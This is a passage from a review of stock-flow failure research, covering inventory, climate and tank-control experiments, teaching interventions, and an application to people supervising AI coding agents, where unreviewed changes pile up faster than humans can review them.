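Sterman and Booth Sweeney worry about these errors because someone who thinks level emissions will stabilise the climate has little reason to support deep cuts soon. The link between the error and people's views on policy is less certain. In the online course, 93 percent of the 167 people who also gave their views wanted strong action to reduce emissions today, though most participants had chosen the wrong graph. But people who sign up for a course on sustainability are unusually concerned about the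 climate, and because nearly everyone agreed, the researchers couldn't test whether understanding made a difference.

### A factory that has to catch up

The carbon dioxide task requires a person to stop a level from growing, while Booth Sweeney and Sterman's manufacturing task requires them to restore a level that has fallen.

A firm receives orders for 10,000 units a week and produces the same number. It keeps 50,000 units in inventory so that it can always fill its orders. In week 5, orders unexpectedly rise to 11,000 a week and stay there. The firm has plenty of capacity, but needs four weeks to change its schedule and make the goods. The student has to sketch production over time.

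For four weeks the firm ships 11,000 units a week and makes only 10,000. The inventory falls by 1,000 a week and reaches 46,000. If production then rose to 11,000, it would match orders again, and the inventory would stay at 46,000. To bring the inventory back to 50,000, production has to run above orders until it has made 4,000 extra units, for instance at 12,000 a week for four weeks.

| Weeks | Orders | Production | Net flow | Inventory at the end |
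|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 5 to 9 | 11,000 | 10,000 | −1,000 | 46,000 |
| 9 to 13 | 11,000 | 12,000 | +1,000 | 50,000 |
| After 13 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Producing 13,000 a week for two weeks would work equally well. On the graph, production has to exceed orders until the area of the excess equals the area of the earlier shortfall.

Because of the delay, goods that leave the factory from week 9 to week 13 are those the manager scheduled from week 5 to week 9. The manager therefore has to schedule 12,000 a week as soon as orders rise, before the inventory has fallen much, and return to 11,000 in week 9, when the inventory is at its lowest. If the manager waits to cut the schedule until the inventory is back at 50,000 in week 13, another four weeks of high production will already be on the way, and the inventory will climb to 54,000.

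The 225 students who did this task were in the same MIT course as those who did the square-wave bathtub task two weeks later. All of them sketched production, and 109 also had to fill in an empty inventory graph on the page.

| Feature of the drawing | Production graph only (116 students) | Production and inventory graphs (109 students) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production equals orders before the rise | 72% | 33% | 53% |
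| Production responds after about four weeks | 59% | 29% | 44% |
| Production overshoots orders | 63% | 23% | 44% |
| The overshoot makes up the amount lost | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Inventory falls at first | – | 68% | 68% |
| Inventory then recovers | – | 56% | 56% |
| Inventory fits the production drawn | – | 10% | 10% |

The average score was 41 percent. In the most common wrong answer, production rose to 11,000 after a delay and stayed there. These students saw that production had to match the new orders, but that rate would only have stopped the inventory from falling, without restoring it. Some students drew the inventory recovering anyway, though production never exceeded orders.

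Booth Sweeney and Sterman call it shocking that 89 percent got the amount of overshoot wrong, a figure that includes everyone who drew no overshoot. Among the 44 percent who did draw one, at most a quarter made it the right size. One student's overshoot was about 3,000 units a week for 15 weeks, or 45,000 extra units, when 4,000 would have been enough. Another student, who reported a doctorate in nonlinear control theory, drew production rising before orders did, although the increase was unexpected in the task.

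Students who had to draw the inventory did worse than those who didn't, averaging 32 percent against 50, although the researchers had expected that drawing it would make students think about it and improve their answers. These averages understate the difference, because the students who drew the inventory also earned points for features the others never had to draw. On the four features of production alone, they averaged 24 percent against 52.

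The group with two graphs may have done worse because thinking about the inventory exposed their confusion about stocks and flows, or because they had more to do in the same ten minutes. The time limit seems the better explanation for at least part of the drop. Only 33 percent of this group showed production equal to orders before week 5, compared with 72 percent of the others. The task states this fact, so students can draw it without understanding accumulation.

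About 60 percent of the students had already played the beer distribution game, in which players run a supply chain and their orders and inventories usually swing up and down. They averaged 46 percent, against 33 for the rest. They were more likely to draw an overshoot (53 against 30 percent) and an inventory that fell and recovered, but the other differences were not statistically significant. They also more often drew production that repeatedly rose and fell. A line that swings above and below the order rate overshoots it at some point, so a student who draws one gets the mark for the overshoot whether or not they know why one is necessary. One student wrote in the margin, "Some sort of wild variation (this is the beer game, right?)". Sixteen percent of the players and 5 percent of the others drew an overshoot of the right size (p = 0.09), so some players may have learned a little more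 from the game than the pattern of swings.

### Controlling a tank for 100 rounds

Someone sketching on paper gets no feedback when the sketch is wrong, whereas a manager in a real warehouse can see that the inventory isn't recovering and order more. Gonzalez and Dutt built a computer simulation called Dynamic Stocks and Flows to study control with this kind of feedback.

The screen shows a tank of water with a red line at the target level. Two pipes bring water in and two take it out. The computer controls one inflow and one outflow, called the environment's, and the person controls the others. In every round the person types an inflow and an outflow in gallons and clicks a button. The screen then shows how much water the environment added or removed and how much is in the tank. The person never learns in advance what the environment will do.

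In Dutt and Gonzalez's experiments in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making*, participants started with 2 gallons in a tank and tried to keep the level within 0.1 gallons of 4 gallons for 100 rounds. They received $5, plus a bonus for each round in which they met the goal. The environment's outflow was always zero, so after letting in the 2 gallons needed to reach the goal, participants only had to drain what the environment added.

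In the first experiment, 32 students faced an inflow that either rose in a straight line from about 2 gallons a round to 10, or fell from 10 to about 2. Either way, 604 gallons entered the tank over the 100 rounds.

A person could have earned the bonus in nearly every round by draining as much as the environment added in the last round, plus any water above 4 gallons or minus any shortfall. The inflow changes by only 0.08 gallons a round, so this simple rule would keep the tank within 0.08 gallons of the goal. Someone who copied the last inflow but forgot to correct for the level would drift 0.08 gallons further off each round and be nearly 1 gallon off after a dozen rounds.

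People learned to control the tank. Their outflow closely followed the environment's inflow, and they used their own inflow less as the rounds went by. But those with the falling inflow held far too much water at first, averaging 7.6 gallons over the first 50 rounds, compared with 4.4 for those with the rising inflow. Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that people learn faster when a quantity is increasing than when it is decreasing.

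The starting values suggest a simpler explanation. In the rising condition, a person who did nothing in the first round would have had 4.08 gallons in the tank, which meets the goal. In the falling condition, the same person would have had 12 gallons and needed to drain 8 of them plus the next round's inflow. The two groups therefore differed in how hard their first few rounds were as well as in the direction of the inflow.

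The second experiment, with 30 other students, helps a little to separate the two explanations. In the rising condition, the inflow climbed quickly from zero and then levelled off near 10 gallons. In the falling condition, it stayed close to 10 until it dropped steeply towards the end. Dutt and Gonzalez expected the most trouble where the inflow changed fastest, early for the rising curve and late for the falling one. But the falling group again did worse in the first 50 rounds, with an average of 7.9 gallons against 4.8, although its inflow hardly changed in that time. In the last 50 rounds, when its inflow dropped steeply, the two groups' water levels didn't differ significantly. The difficulty is therefore more likely to come from the large inflow at the start than from its downward slope. An experiment in which both inflows began at the same rate could settle the matter.

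Participants in this simulation can succeed without being able to draw the level from its flows, because they see the level after every decision and can correct it. Their decisions also take effect at once, whereas the factory has a four-week delay.

### Whether understanding accumulation predicts good control

If people manage stocks badly because they misunderstand accumulation, those who understand it better should manage stocks better, as many researchers had assumed. Strohhecker tested this assumption in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* with 79 students in the final semester of a business degree in Frankfurt.

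The students first ran a simulated company that makes pump parts. In each of 26 weeks they decided how many units to start producing, and a batch reached the warehouse in the fourth week. Customers ordered about 1,000 units a week, but fewer if deliveries were late and slightly more if they were reliable. The students had to keep the total cost of storage, production runs, late deliveries and lost sales as low as possible. Afterwards they took a test of five accumulation tasks, including a version of the department store task, the manufacturing task and a bathtub task. They earned more money for doing better on each part.

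The company began with 4,000 units in its warehouse, enough for four weeks of orders, and none in production. Production takes three weeks, so by Little's law a steady business selling 1,000 units a week needs about 3,000 units in production. A good manager therefore has to start more than 1,000 units a week at the beginning, even though the warehouse is full.

Strohhecker used a rule of Sterman's as a benchmark:

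units to start = expected orders + part of the gap in the warehouse + part of the gap in production

Each gap is the wanted level minus the actual one. With the best settings, the rule closes about a tenth of the warehouse gap and a quarter of the production gap each week. The expected orders term holds the levels steady, and the two gap terms return them to the wanted levels. Because the rule includes goods already in production, it avoids scheduling them twice. Its cost was about −€8,500, meaning that the extra sales more than covered all the other costs.

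Only a few of the 72 students with usable results came close. Starting as many units each week as customers had ordered that week would have cost €146,905, and 33 students did worse. Starting 1,000 units a week, and none in the last four weeks, would have cost €180,110, and 27 students did worse.

The students averaged 49 percent on the accumulation test. Those with higher scores tended to have lower costs, with a standardised coefficient of −0.31 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one; p = 0.008). Test scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in cost.

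For 63 of the students, Strohhecker also had grades in economics and business courses and the results of an intelligence test from their admission to the school. Among these students, the coefficient for understanding accumulation was −0.28, close to its value for all the students. When he added the grades and test results to the analysis, it shrank to −0.10 and was no longer significant (p = 0.48). Of the three measures, only intelligence still predicted costs (p = 0.04).

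This doesn't show that understanding accumulation is useless for control. Students with higher intelligence scores and better grades also understood accumulation better, and an analysis of 63 people can't reliably separate the effects of the three. Strohhecker also advises caution. If intelligent people control a system better partly because they understand accumulation, adjusting for intelligence hides part of the effect he was looking for.

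A later study by Strohhecker and Leyer (2019), *How stock-flow failure and general cognitive ability impact performance*, supports this possibility. They found that general cognitive ability affects control partly through stock-flow thinking and partly directly. The total effect of ability was larger than the effect of stock-flow thinking. They advise companies to add tests of stock-flow thinking when choosing operational managers, but to give more weight to general ability and somewhat less to training against stock-flow failure.

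Their advice on training goes further than such evidence can support. A comparison of people who do and don't already understand accumulation can't show how much a person would gain from learning it, and even a modest gain may be worthwhile if the lesson is short. A company might be able to improve its managers' understanding of accumulation, but it can't raise their general ability.

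## Teaching people to judge accumulation

Only experiments that teach people and then test them can show how much a lesson on accumulation helps, and there are reasons to expect the benefit to be small. Sterman points out in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* that even studying calculus, where accumulation is a central idea, doesn't prevent stock-flow failure. People also find it hard to apply a principle from one subject to another, and training in statistics does surprisingly little to correct common errors about probability. The few earlier studies of system dynamics courses had mixed results, so he tested his own course.

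### A half-term course at MIT

In the autumn of 2008, Sterman gave the department store task to everyone at the first session of his introductory course. Of the 255 students, 51 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest and 38 percent when it was emptiest, results similar to those of earlier classes.

The course had eleven 80-minute sessions. Two dealt only with stocks and flows, though later sessions often used the ideas. Students also read the textbook chapters on the subject and did one assignment on it, which included a single exercise in drawing a level from its flows.

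In the ninth session, a week after the assignment was due, 167 of the original students took an unannounced second test. Sterman didn't want to reward people for remembering the first test, so he gave each student one of the eight patterns of flows from Cronin and colleagues' drawing experiment instead. The scores on the two tests therefore can't be compared. He compared the drawings with those of the 2007 class, who had done the same task on their first day.

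| Pattern of the net flow | Wrong drawings, 2007 class before the course | Wrong drawings, 2008 class in the ninth session |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (2 patterns) | 21% | 15% |
| Rising or falling in a straight line (3 patterns) | 46% | 15% |
| Changing in a curve or reversing (3 patterns) | 64% | 41% |
| All | 46% | 25% |

The small gain on the constant flows could be due to chance, but the other gains probably are not. The share of all students who drew a level shaped like a flow fell from 32.6 to 12.7 percent. Half of the wrong drawings copied a flow, down from 71 percent the year before.

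Sterman didn't assign students to the two classes at random, so they may have differed in some way he didn't measure, though their backgrounds were nearly identical and they had the same teacher in the same room. Weaker students may also have dropped out by the ninth session, but those who stayed had done no better on the first day than those who left, and many left only because the course was full. A tenth of the students had attended a half-day workshop with similar exercises that spring, which may have added a little to the gain.

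Students who answered the store questions correctly on the first day were no more likely than the others to draw the level correctly later. Sterman takes this as a sign that the improvement didn't come from people who already understood the subject. The result may also mean that the two tasks need different skills. If so, the study can't show whether the course helps anyone find when a store is fullest.

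### A randomised course in India

*Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (2023), a study at the Indian Institute of Technology in Mandi, has the better design. Ninety students, mostly engineering undergraduates, had applied for a course on modelling social systems. A computer chose 45 at random for the course, and the other 45 served as the comparison group.

In February 2019, the two groups did equally poorly on the department store task. In the group chosen to take the course, 18 percent identified when the store was fullest and 18 percent when it was emptiest, compared with 20 and 16 percent in the other group. The first group then had 42 hours of lectures, computer modelling, exercises and projects over five months. Both groups drew the stock level for four patterns of flows in April and four more in June.

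| Pattern | Date | Taught students who drew it correctly | Untaught students who drew it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April | 69% | 58% |
| 2 | April | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | April | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | April | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | June | 98% | 38% |
| 6 | June | 82% | 27% |
| 7 | June | 76% | 16% |
| 8 | June | 62% | 13% |
| All | | 64% | 27% |

In April, halfway through the course, the taught students got 48 percent of the drawings right and the others got 31 percent. In June, the taught students got 79 percent right and the others 23 percent. Most of the benefit appeared in the second half of the course, when the taught students had spent many more hours on the subject than the MIT students had.

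The differences on the first and fourth patterns could be due to chance. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* attributes the lack of a clear difference to both patterns being easy, but untaught students got the fourth wrong more often than any other. More likely, the taught students hadn't yet learned enough in April to draw the fourth pattern, since only 10 of the 45 managed it.

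Among the wrong drawings, 59 percent in the taught group and 86 percent in the other group copied a flow. These copies made up about 21 percent of all drawings in the taught group and about 63 percent in the other. On the last three patterns, students who were wrong copied a flow about equally often in both groups.

A computer chose who took the course, so the difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the course. But the untaught students took no other course in its place, so some of the gain may come from months of practice with graphs in general. Two postgraduates marked all 720 drawings by eye and never disagreed, though knowing who had taken the course could have swayed them, if they did know.

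Teaching raised the share of correct drawings from 27 percent among untaught students to 64 percent among taught students in Mandi, and from 54 to 75 percent at MIT. The gain was larger in Mandi, where students had more room to improve, although the taught students there still did worse than those at MIT. The Mandi researchers suggest that the MIT students benefited from a background in management, but 58 percent of the MIT class had their highest degree in a technical field.

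### Earlier courses

Sterman's review covers four earlier attempts to measure what such teaching does. Pala and Vennix (2005) ran three experiments, each with a different task:

- On the department store task, students in a system dynamics course improved more than students in a research methods course. Both groups did the same task twice, and the two groups differed in age and other ways.
- On the factory task, in which production has to run above orders to restore an inventory, students did significantly worse after a full semester of system dynamics than before it.
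- On the task of choosing carbon dioxide emissions that stabilise the amount in the atmosphere, there was no significant improvement.

The drop in scores on the factory task is surprising because having seen the questions before should have helped the students. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the course, such as less effort the second time, may have caused the drop.

After Kainz and Ossimitz's 90-minute lesson, the average score on the square-wave bathtub task rose from 36 to 54 percent, still well below what MIT students had scored without any teaching. The second test used essentially the same questions as the first. Of the 94 students who took the first test and the lesson, only 64 took the second test. If those who expected to do badly stayed away, the average would have risen even if the lesson had taught the remaining students nothing.

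The other two studies are too small to support firm conclusions. Lyneis and Lyneis (2003) found that 14 students near the end of a system dynamics course did better on the department store task than economics students at the start of theirs. Jensen (2008) had people balance simulated populations of rabbits and foxes. System dynamics students in Bergen (15 people), engineering students in Stockholm (22) and first-year students in Uppsala (10) succeeded about equally often.

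### A question that makes people think

A course takes weeks, so researchers have also looked for help that takes minutes. Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan started from the idea that stock-flow failure comes from relying on fast, intuitive thinking instead of slower, analytical thinking. In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, they tested two brief interventions on 400 people. People who answered an analytical question just before the department store task were significantly more likely to get the questions about the level right, although a statistically significant gain in a sample of that size can still be modest.

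People learn nothing about stocks and flows from such a question. If it helps, some of them must already know enough to solve the task but not use that knowledge, as the experiments with reworded questions also suggested. But people were asked the question just before the task, so the benefit may last only a few minutes, and an organisation that relied on it might have to ask the question every time someone read a chart.

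### Comparing two similar problems

People often find a common principle by comparing two cases that share it. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) gave 63 people two practice problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank. Step-by-step instructions showed when the inflow was larger than the outflow and when it was smaller, and the text supplied the correct answers. Participants sketched the level for both problems, wrote down what the problems had in common, and immediately moved on to the department store task. The whole exercise took about 20 minutes.

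The practice graphs could resemble the store graph in two ways. The level could behave the same, rising and then falling below where it started, and the graphs could look the same, with 30 time periods and similar numbers. A second experiment, with 83 people, used practice problems that were less alike, so that people would have to look past appearances.

| Practice graphs, compared with the store graph | First experiment: right about "fullest", "emptiest" | Second experiment: right about "fullest", "emptiest" |
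|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, same look | 75%, 80% | 74%, 79% |
| Same behaviour, different look | 50%, 58% | 57%, 52% |
| Different behaviour, same look | 39%, 33% | 62%, 71% |
| Different behaviour, different look | 46%, 46% | 60%, 40% |

The people in the top row did best in both experiments, but their practice graphs were the store graph with a different story. Although they had just read when its inflow exceeded its outflow, more than a fifth of their answers about the level were wrong. The people in the row below are the real test of analogy, because they had to apply what they had learned to a graph they hadn't seen. They did only slightly better than people whose practice graphs had nothing in common with the task, and their group had only 12 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

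Gonzalez and Wong are more optimistic. In their first experiment, 66 percent of people who had practised on graphs with the same behaviour correctly identified when the stock was fullest, compared with 42 percent of the others. They report this difference as significant at the 5 percent level, but their chi-squared value of 3.56 corresponds to a probability of about 6 percent. The difference in identifying when the stock was emptiest, 72 against 39 percent, is significant. In the second experiment, practising on graphs with similar behaviour made no significant difference on either question. Their claim that comparison helps is based on the 25 people who had drawn the stock level incorrectly in a practice problem. Among them, 67 percent of those given similar problems identified when the stock was fullest, against 23 percent of those who were not.

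Everyone in both experiments read the instructions, so we can't tell how much the whole exercise helped. The instructions may have helped everyone a little, since 54 percent of participants overall in the first experiment and 63 percent in the second found the moment when the stock was highest, compared with 44 percent of Cronin and colleagues' MIT students. Gonzalez later listed analogies among the interventions that researchers had tried "with little or no success".

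### Watching or running a simulation

Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues (2018) tried teaching people with a video in *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control*. They asked 399 people online to help an imaginary diabetic whose blood sugar was rising or falling to reach a steady level. Participants used a slider from 0 to 200 units to change either the insulin, which removes sugar from the blood, or the soda, which adds it.

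After one problem, each person watched a five-to-six-minute video in which a narrator solved the same problem with different numbers, using the simulated water tank from Dynamic Stocks and Flows, and explained the strategy. The person then got a second problem, in which the blood sugar moved in the same direction but they controlled the other flow.

On average, people came 14.8 units closer to the correct answer on the second problem. This average is misleading, because the people who improved had gone from a harder problem to an easier one. They came 34 units closer, while those who had the easier problem first ended up about 5 units further off. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that they can't credit the improvement to the video alone.

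The researchers assigned people to the problems at random, which allows a fairer comparison. For each problem, one group solved it first, before seeing any video, and a different group solved it second.

| Problem and correct response | Exactly right, as first problem | Exactly right, as second problem after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar rising, raise insulin | 21% | 22% |
| Blood sugar rising, cut soda | 9% | 23% |
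| Blood sugar falling, cut insulin | 17% | 28% |
| Blood sugar falling, add soda | 9% | 9% |

Averaged over the four problems, the share of people who answered correctly rose from about 14 to 21 percent, so about four in five still got the wrong answer. The gain reflects both the video and the practice people got from solving an earlier problem.

When blood sugar was falling (the bottom row), people chose far too little soda, by an average of 61 units as a first problem and 48 after the video. Gonzalez and colleagues explain this by "valence", or whether people see a flow as good or bad. Soda is bad for a diabetic, so people hesitate to prescribe it even when the level requires it. A lesson on accumulation may have to overcome people's feelings about the quantity as well as their mistake about how it builds up.

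People may learn more from running a simulation themselves. In *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, some participants played two rounds of a climate simulator while others played Tetris. All of them then sketched emissions and absorption to fit a given curve of carbon dioxide. Those who had used the simulator were less likely to copy the shape of the curve. But they had practised on the same subject minutes earlier, and the Mandi researchers warn that such a simulator may correct people's mistakes about the climate but not in other subjects.

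### Who does well without teaching

Some people solve these tasks without help, and researchers have looked for what sets them apart. In the Dutch study of 115 business students, Raaijmakers and colleagues used questionnaires to measure three aspects of thinking style. Students who enjoy hard thinking got more answers right (a correlation of 0.27), and so did those who prefer to deliberate before deciding (0.24). How strongly students wanted a definite answer made no difference. For each extra point on the seven-point deliberation scale, the odds of getting at least three of the four answers right were 2.8 times as high. One point is a large difference, though, about one and a half times the typical spread between students, and the two correlations each account for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in scores.

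The evidence on mathematics is less consistent. According to the Mandi paper's summary, Qi and Gonzalez found in 2015 and 2019 that Chinese students with better mathematical knowledge understood stocks and flows better, and that Chinese students outperformed those at Western institutions. The first finding is better evidence that mathematical knowledge helps. The second is weak support because the two groups of students differ in much more than their mathematics lessons.

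Yet at MIT, Sterman found that neither field of study nor degree programme made a difference on either test. His students may all have known enough mathematics already that further training added nothing. The Mandi results are harder to explain, because those students came from technical fields at one of India's leading institutes, and fewer than one in five could say when the store was fullest. None of these studies tested whether teaching people mathematics improves their judgment of accumulation.

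Sterman found that men did better than women, even after he allowed for education, age and work experience. He offers no explanation that his data could test.

### What a trainer can expect

The studies differ in how they measured success, and this affects how far a trainer can rely on them.

| Study | Compared with | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Sterman | The previous year's class | A different task about a store, a week after the assignment |
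| The Mandi course | Applicants turned away at random | A different task about a store, during the course and at its end |
| Pala and Vennix, store task | Students in another course | The same task again |
| Pala and Vennix, factory and climate tasks | No other group | The same task again |
| Kainz and Ossimitz | No other group | Almost the same questions again |
| Gonzalez and Wong | Random groups with other practice graphs | The store task, immediately |
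| Gonzalez and colleagues | Random groups without the video | Another blood sugar problem, immediately |
| *Experience in a Climate Microworld* | A random group that played Tetris | A climate task on paper, immediately |

The evidence is strongest for teaching people to draw a level from its flows. A few hours of classes, with reading and an assignment, can be expected to help about 20 more people in every 100 draw it correctly, and a longer course may help more. Between a quarter and a third of well-educated students will probably still get it wrong, and more will do so on difficult patterns.

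The evidence that courses help people find a peak is weaker, because Pala and Vennix gave people the same task twice and Lyneis and Lyneis had only 14 trained students. No course in these studies clearly improved people's ability to choose a flow that holds or restores a level, and scores on the factory task fell. A trainer who wants people to control a stock should therefore have them practise controlling one, although nobody has shown that this works better.

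No study that found a gain tested people on a new kind of problem weeks after the teaching had ended. Sterman asks whether his students would recognise a stock outside a system dynamics class, where they are not prompted to look for one, and how long the skill lasts. An organisation that trains its staff in batches could find out at little cost by choosing at random who goes first. A month or two after the first batch finishes, and before the second starts, it could give everyone a problem from their own work that the course did not cover.

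## Keeping an account of what builds up in an automated process

Someone in charge of a dozen AI agents sees finished tasks, error messages and requests for approval over weeks, and can look up what they don't know. The people in the stock-flow experiments were mostly students who had ten minutes to answer four questions about a two-line graph on paper. Their results apply to supervisors only if people still make the same mistakes when they know the field and the process is real.

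### Medical students and body fluids

Doctors have to manage many levels. When a patient can't drink, for example, the doctor has to balance the fluid going in through a drip against the fluid coming out as urine. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, gave the department store graph to 180 medical students and to 180 students at a non-medical school in the same city. Each student saw it with one of six stories, four of them medical.

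| Story | "Highest": medical students | "Highest": other students | "Lowest": medical students | "Lowest": other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% | 41% | 23% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% | 59% | 27% |
| All | 29% | 13% | 23% | 14% |

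The medical students did better overall, but their biggest lead was on the story about shoppers, where medical knowledge doesn't help. Years of medical school also had almost no correlation with right answers, at 0.06 for the highest point and 0.02 for the lowest.

Three of the medical stories may not be fair tests, because their lines don't strictly show flows into and out of the stock. In the glucose story, the lines showed the body's production of glucagon and insulin, hormones that raise and lower blood sugar, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in the glucose level. In the bone story, the lines showed the activity of the cells that build and break down bone, and in the temperature story, they showed the body's efforts to stay warm and to cool down. A student who knew the physiology had good reason to hesitate. The fluids story has proper flows, and there the medical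 students did much better than the others at finding the highest point, though two in three still got it wrong.

Brunstein and colleagues point out that their medical students had on average only a year and a half of training and answered online, while the other participants used paper. The study therefore provides little evidence about a doctor with twenty years on the wards, or an engineer who has run the same system for ten.

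### Pouring water through a funnel

Researchers of naturalistic decision making study how experienced people decide in their ordinary work. According to Größler and Strohhecker's *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments*, these researchers object more broadly that the failures come from artificial tests, and that the rules of thumb that fail there work well in real life. Booth Sweeney and Sterman reply that managers work with graphs anyway. Both sides assume that people handle real, visible stocks well, and Größler and Strohhecker tested that assumption with 71 business students.

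Each student poured red water from a flask through a funnel into a beaker, trying to fill the beaker to a line at 98 millilitres as fast as possible. This is hard because the funnel keeps emptying after the pouring stops, so someone who stops when the beaker reaches the line will end up with too much. The right moment to stop is when the beaker and funnel together hold 98 millilitres. Students could earn up to about €5 per attempt and lost 20 cents for every millilitre they were off.

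The students missed the line by 20.5 millilitres on average at the first attempt and by 17.4 at the second. Größler and Strohhecker conclude that a tangible task is no easier, and compare their result with an alcohol simulator in which drinkers ended up 21 percent above their target. But the 21 percent is an average overshoot, while the 20.5 millilitres counts misses in both directions. At the first attempt 31 students poured too much and 35 too little, and the average beaker was only about 6 millilitres over. Forgetting the liquid still in the funnel would lead students to pour too much, so it can't explain why about half of them poured too little. Judging a volume by eye, at speed, is difficult even for someone who understands how the funnel works.

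The students had also done five accumulation tasks on paper, averaging 56 percent correct, and their scores had almost no relation to how close they came to the line (correlations of 0.02 and 0.12). A paper test is therefore a poor way to pick out people who will be good with a visible stock. In Strohhecker's simulated company, which students ran from figures on a screen, paper scores weakly predicted costs. Supervising software is more like running that company than like pouring water, since nobody can see the stock.

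### What supports applying this to AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people who supervise AI agents to judge a total, a backlog or a build-up. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest. Sixteen developers at one company each directed several coding agents at once, with and without a dashboard that showed what every agent was doing. With the dashboard, they finished 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2, and their rating of how clearly they saw overall progress rose from 3.4 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. But nobody checked these ratings against actual progress. The sessions lasted 20 minutes and left out reviewing and merging the code, so nothing had time to pile up.

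Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), took people through a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Participants allowed or denied actions one at a time, or set standing rules for them. The experiment tested single decisions, so a person could make all 18 well without knowing how much access the assistant had by the evening.

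Applying the laboratory findings to these supervisors is therefore an inference, but the arithmetic is the same for any stock, and people with far more schooling than the tasks require have failed with stocks of shoppers, money, water and carbon dioxide. Supervisors also get most of their information as flows, which people handle worst. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt sure of the result while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a fault.

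A real organisation can also lose track of a level for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) is a case study of automation in accounting, where workers lost skill as they relied more on the software, and both they and their managers could fail to notice. Skill has no unit of measurement and the study covers one case, so this is only an illustration.

However, a supervisor can wait, look at the level and correct it, as the people controlling the simulated water tank did. The inference is strongest where nobody sees the level.

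### What automation changes

Automation speeds up the inflow. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs three and a half to ten hours to read what one agent writes in an hour. One developer mentioned in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another had a backlog of changes because the agents wrote faster than people could review.

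The outflow still depends largely on human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a survey of 86 systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 percent of one system's work and 30 percent of the other's. At a thousand tasks a week, the difference is 90 extra reviews, which a manager would not expect from the accuracy figures.

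The best record of what happens next is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged (accepted into the shared code) each month. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers.

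| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review about tripled in a year, from 11 to 32 percent, but the number of such changes grew about ninefold if the shares and the volumes start from the same baseline. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there would be 310 in the same period a year later, so the number without review would rise from 11 to 99. The number of changes with a written comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout.

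No visible queue formed, because the extra changes were merged. The company had set merged changes per engineer as its measure of success, and that number nearly doubled, as intended. But it counts a flow, so it could not have shown a manager how many unreviewed changes the code now contained. He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped, and the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. They warn, though, that this measure misses many defects, and their company was unusually willing to adopt AI.

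Reviewers may also keep a queue moving by looking less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments, while the changes stayed about the same size. In the same projects, approval of changes by human programmers fell. The time a review took to arrive grew 3.5-fold. If that time was spent waiting and changes came in at least as fast as before, Little's law implies that the number waiting grew by at least the same factor. The paper attributes these trends to habituation under a growing workload, though improvements in the agents' code could explain some of the rise in approvals.

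*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

Software can take over part of the reviewing, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed about a thousand developers, gives little reason to think that this solves the problem of review volume. The survey results are correlations, and the interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

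Activity is easy to count because every merge and approval leaves a timestamp. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), a position paper with no data of its own, cites an industry report that found a sharp rise in how much recently merged code programmers soon delete. The report's findings could not show whether they were discarding bad code or finally tidying up old code. Even with an accurate count of deletions, a manager would not know how much bad code remains.

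### Six steps

A supervisor who keeps an account of the level, much as a shop does when it takes stock, doesn't have to infer it from its flows. Nobody has tested whether this helps people who supervise AI agents. It probably would, because people read a plotted level far better than they infer one from its flows.

1. Name the stock and its unit. "Review workload" is too vague to count. "Merged changes that no person has reviewed" is a stock, and its unit is changes. The definition has to settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether an approval without a comment is a review.
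2. Count it once, on a known date, from the thing itself (here, the code repository). Without a starting count, a record of the flows gives only the change in the level.
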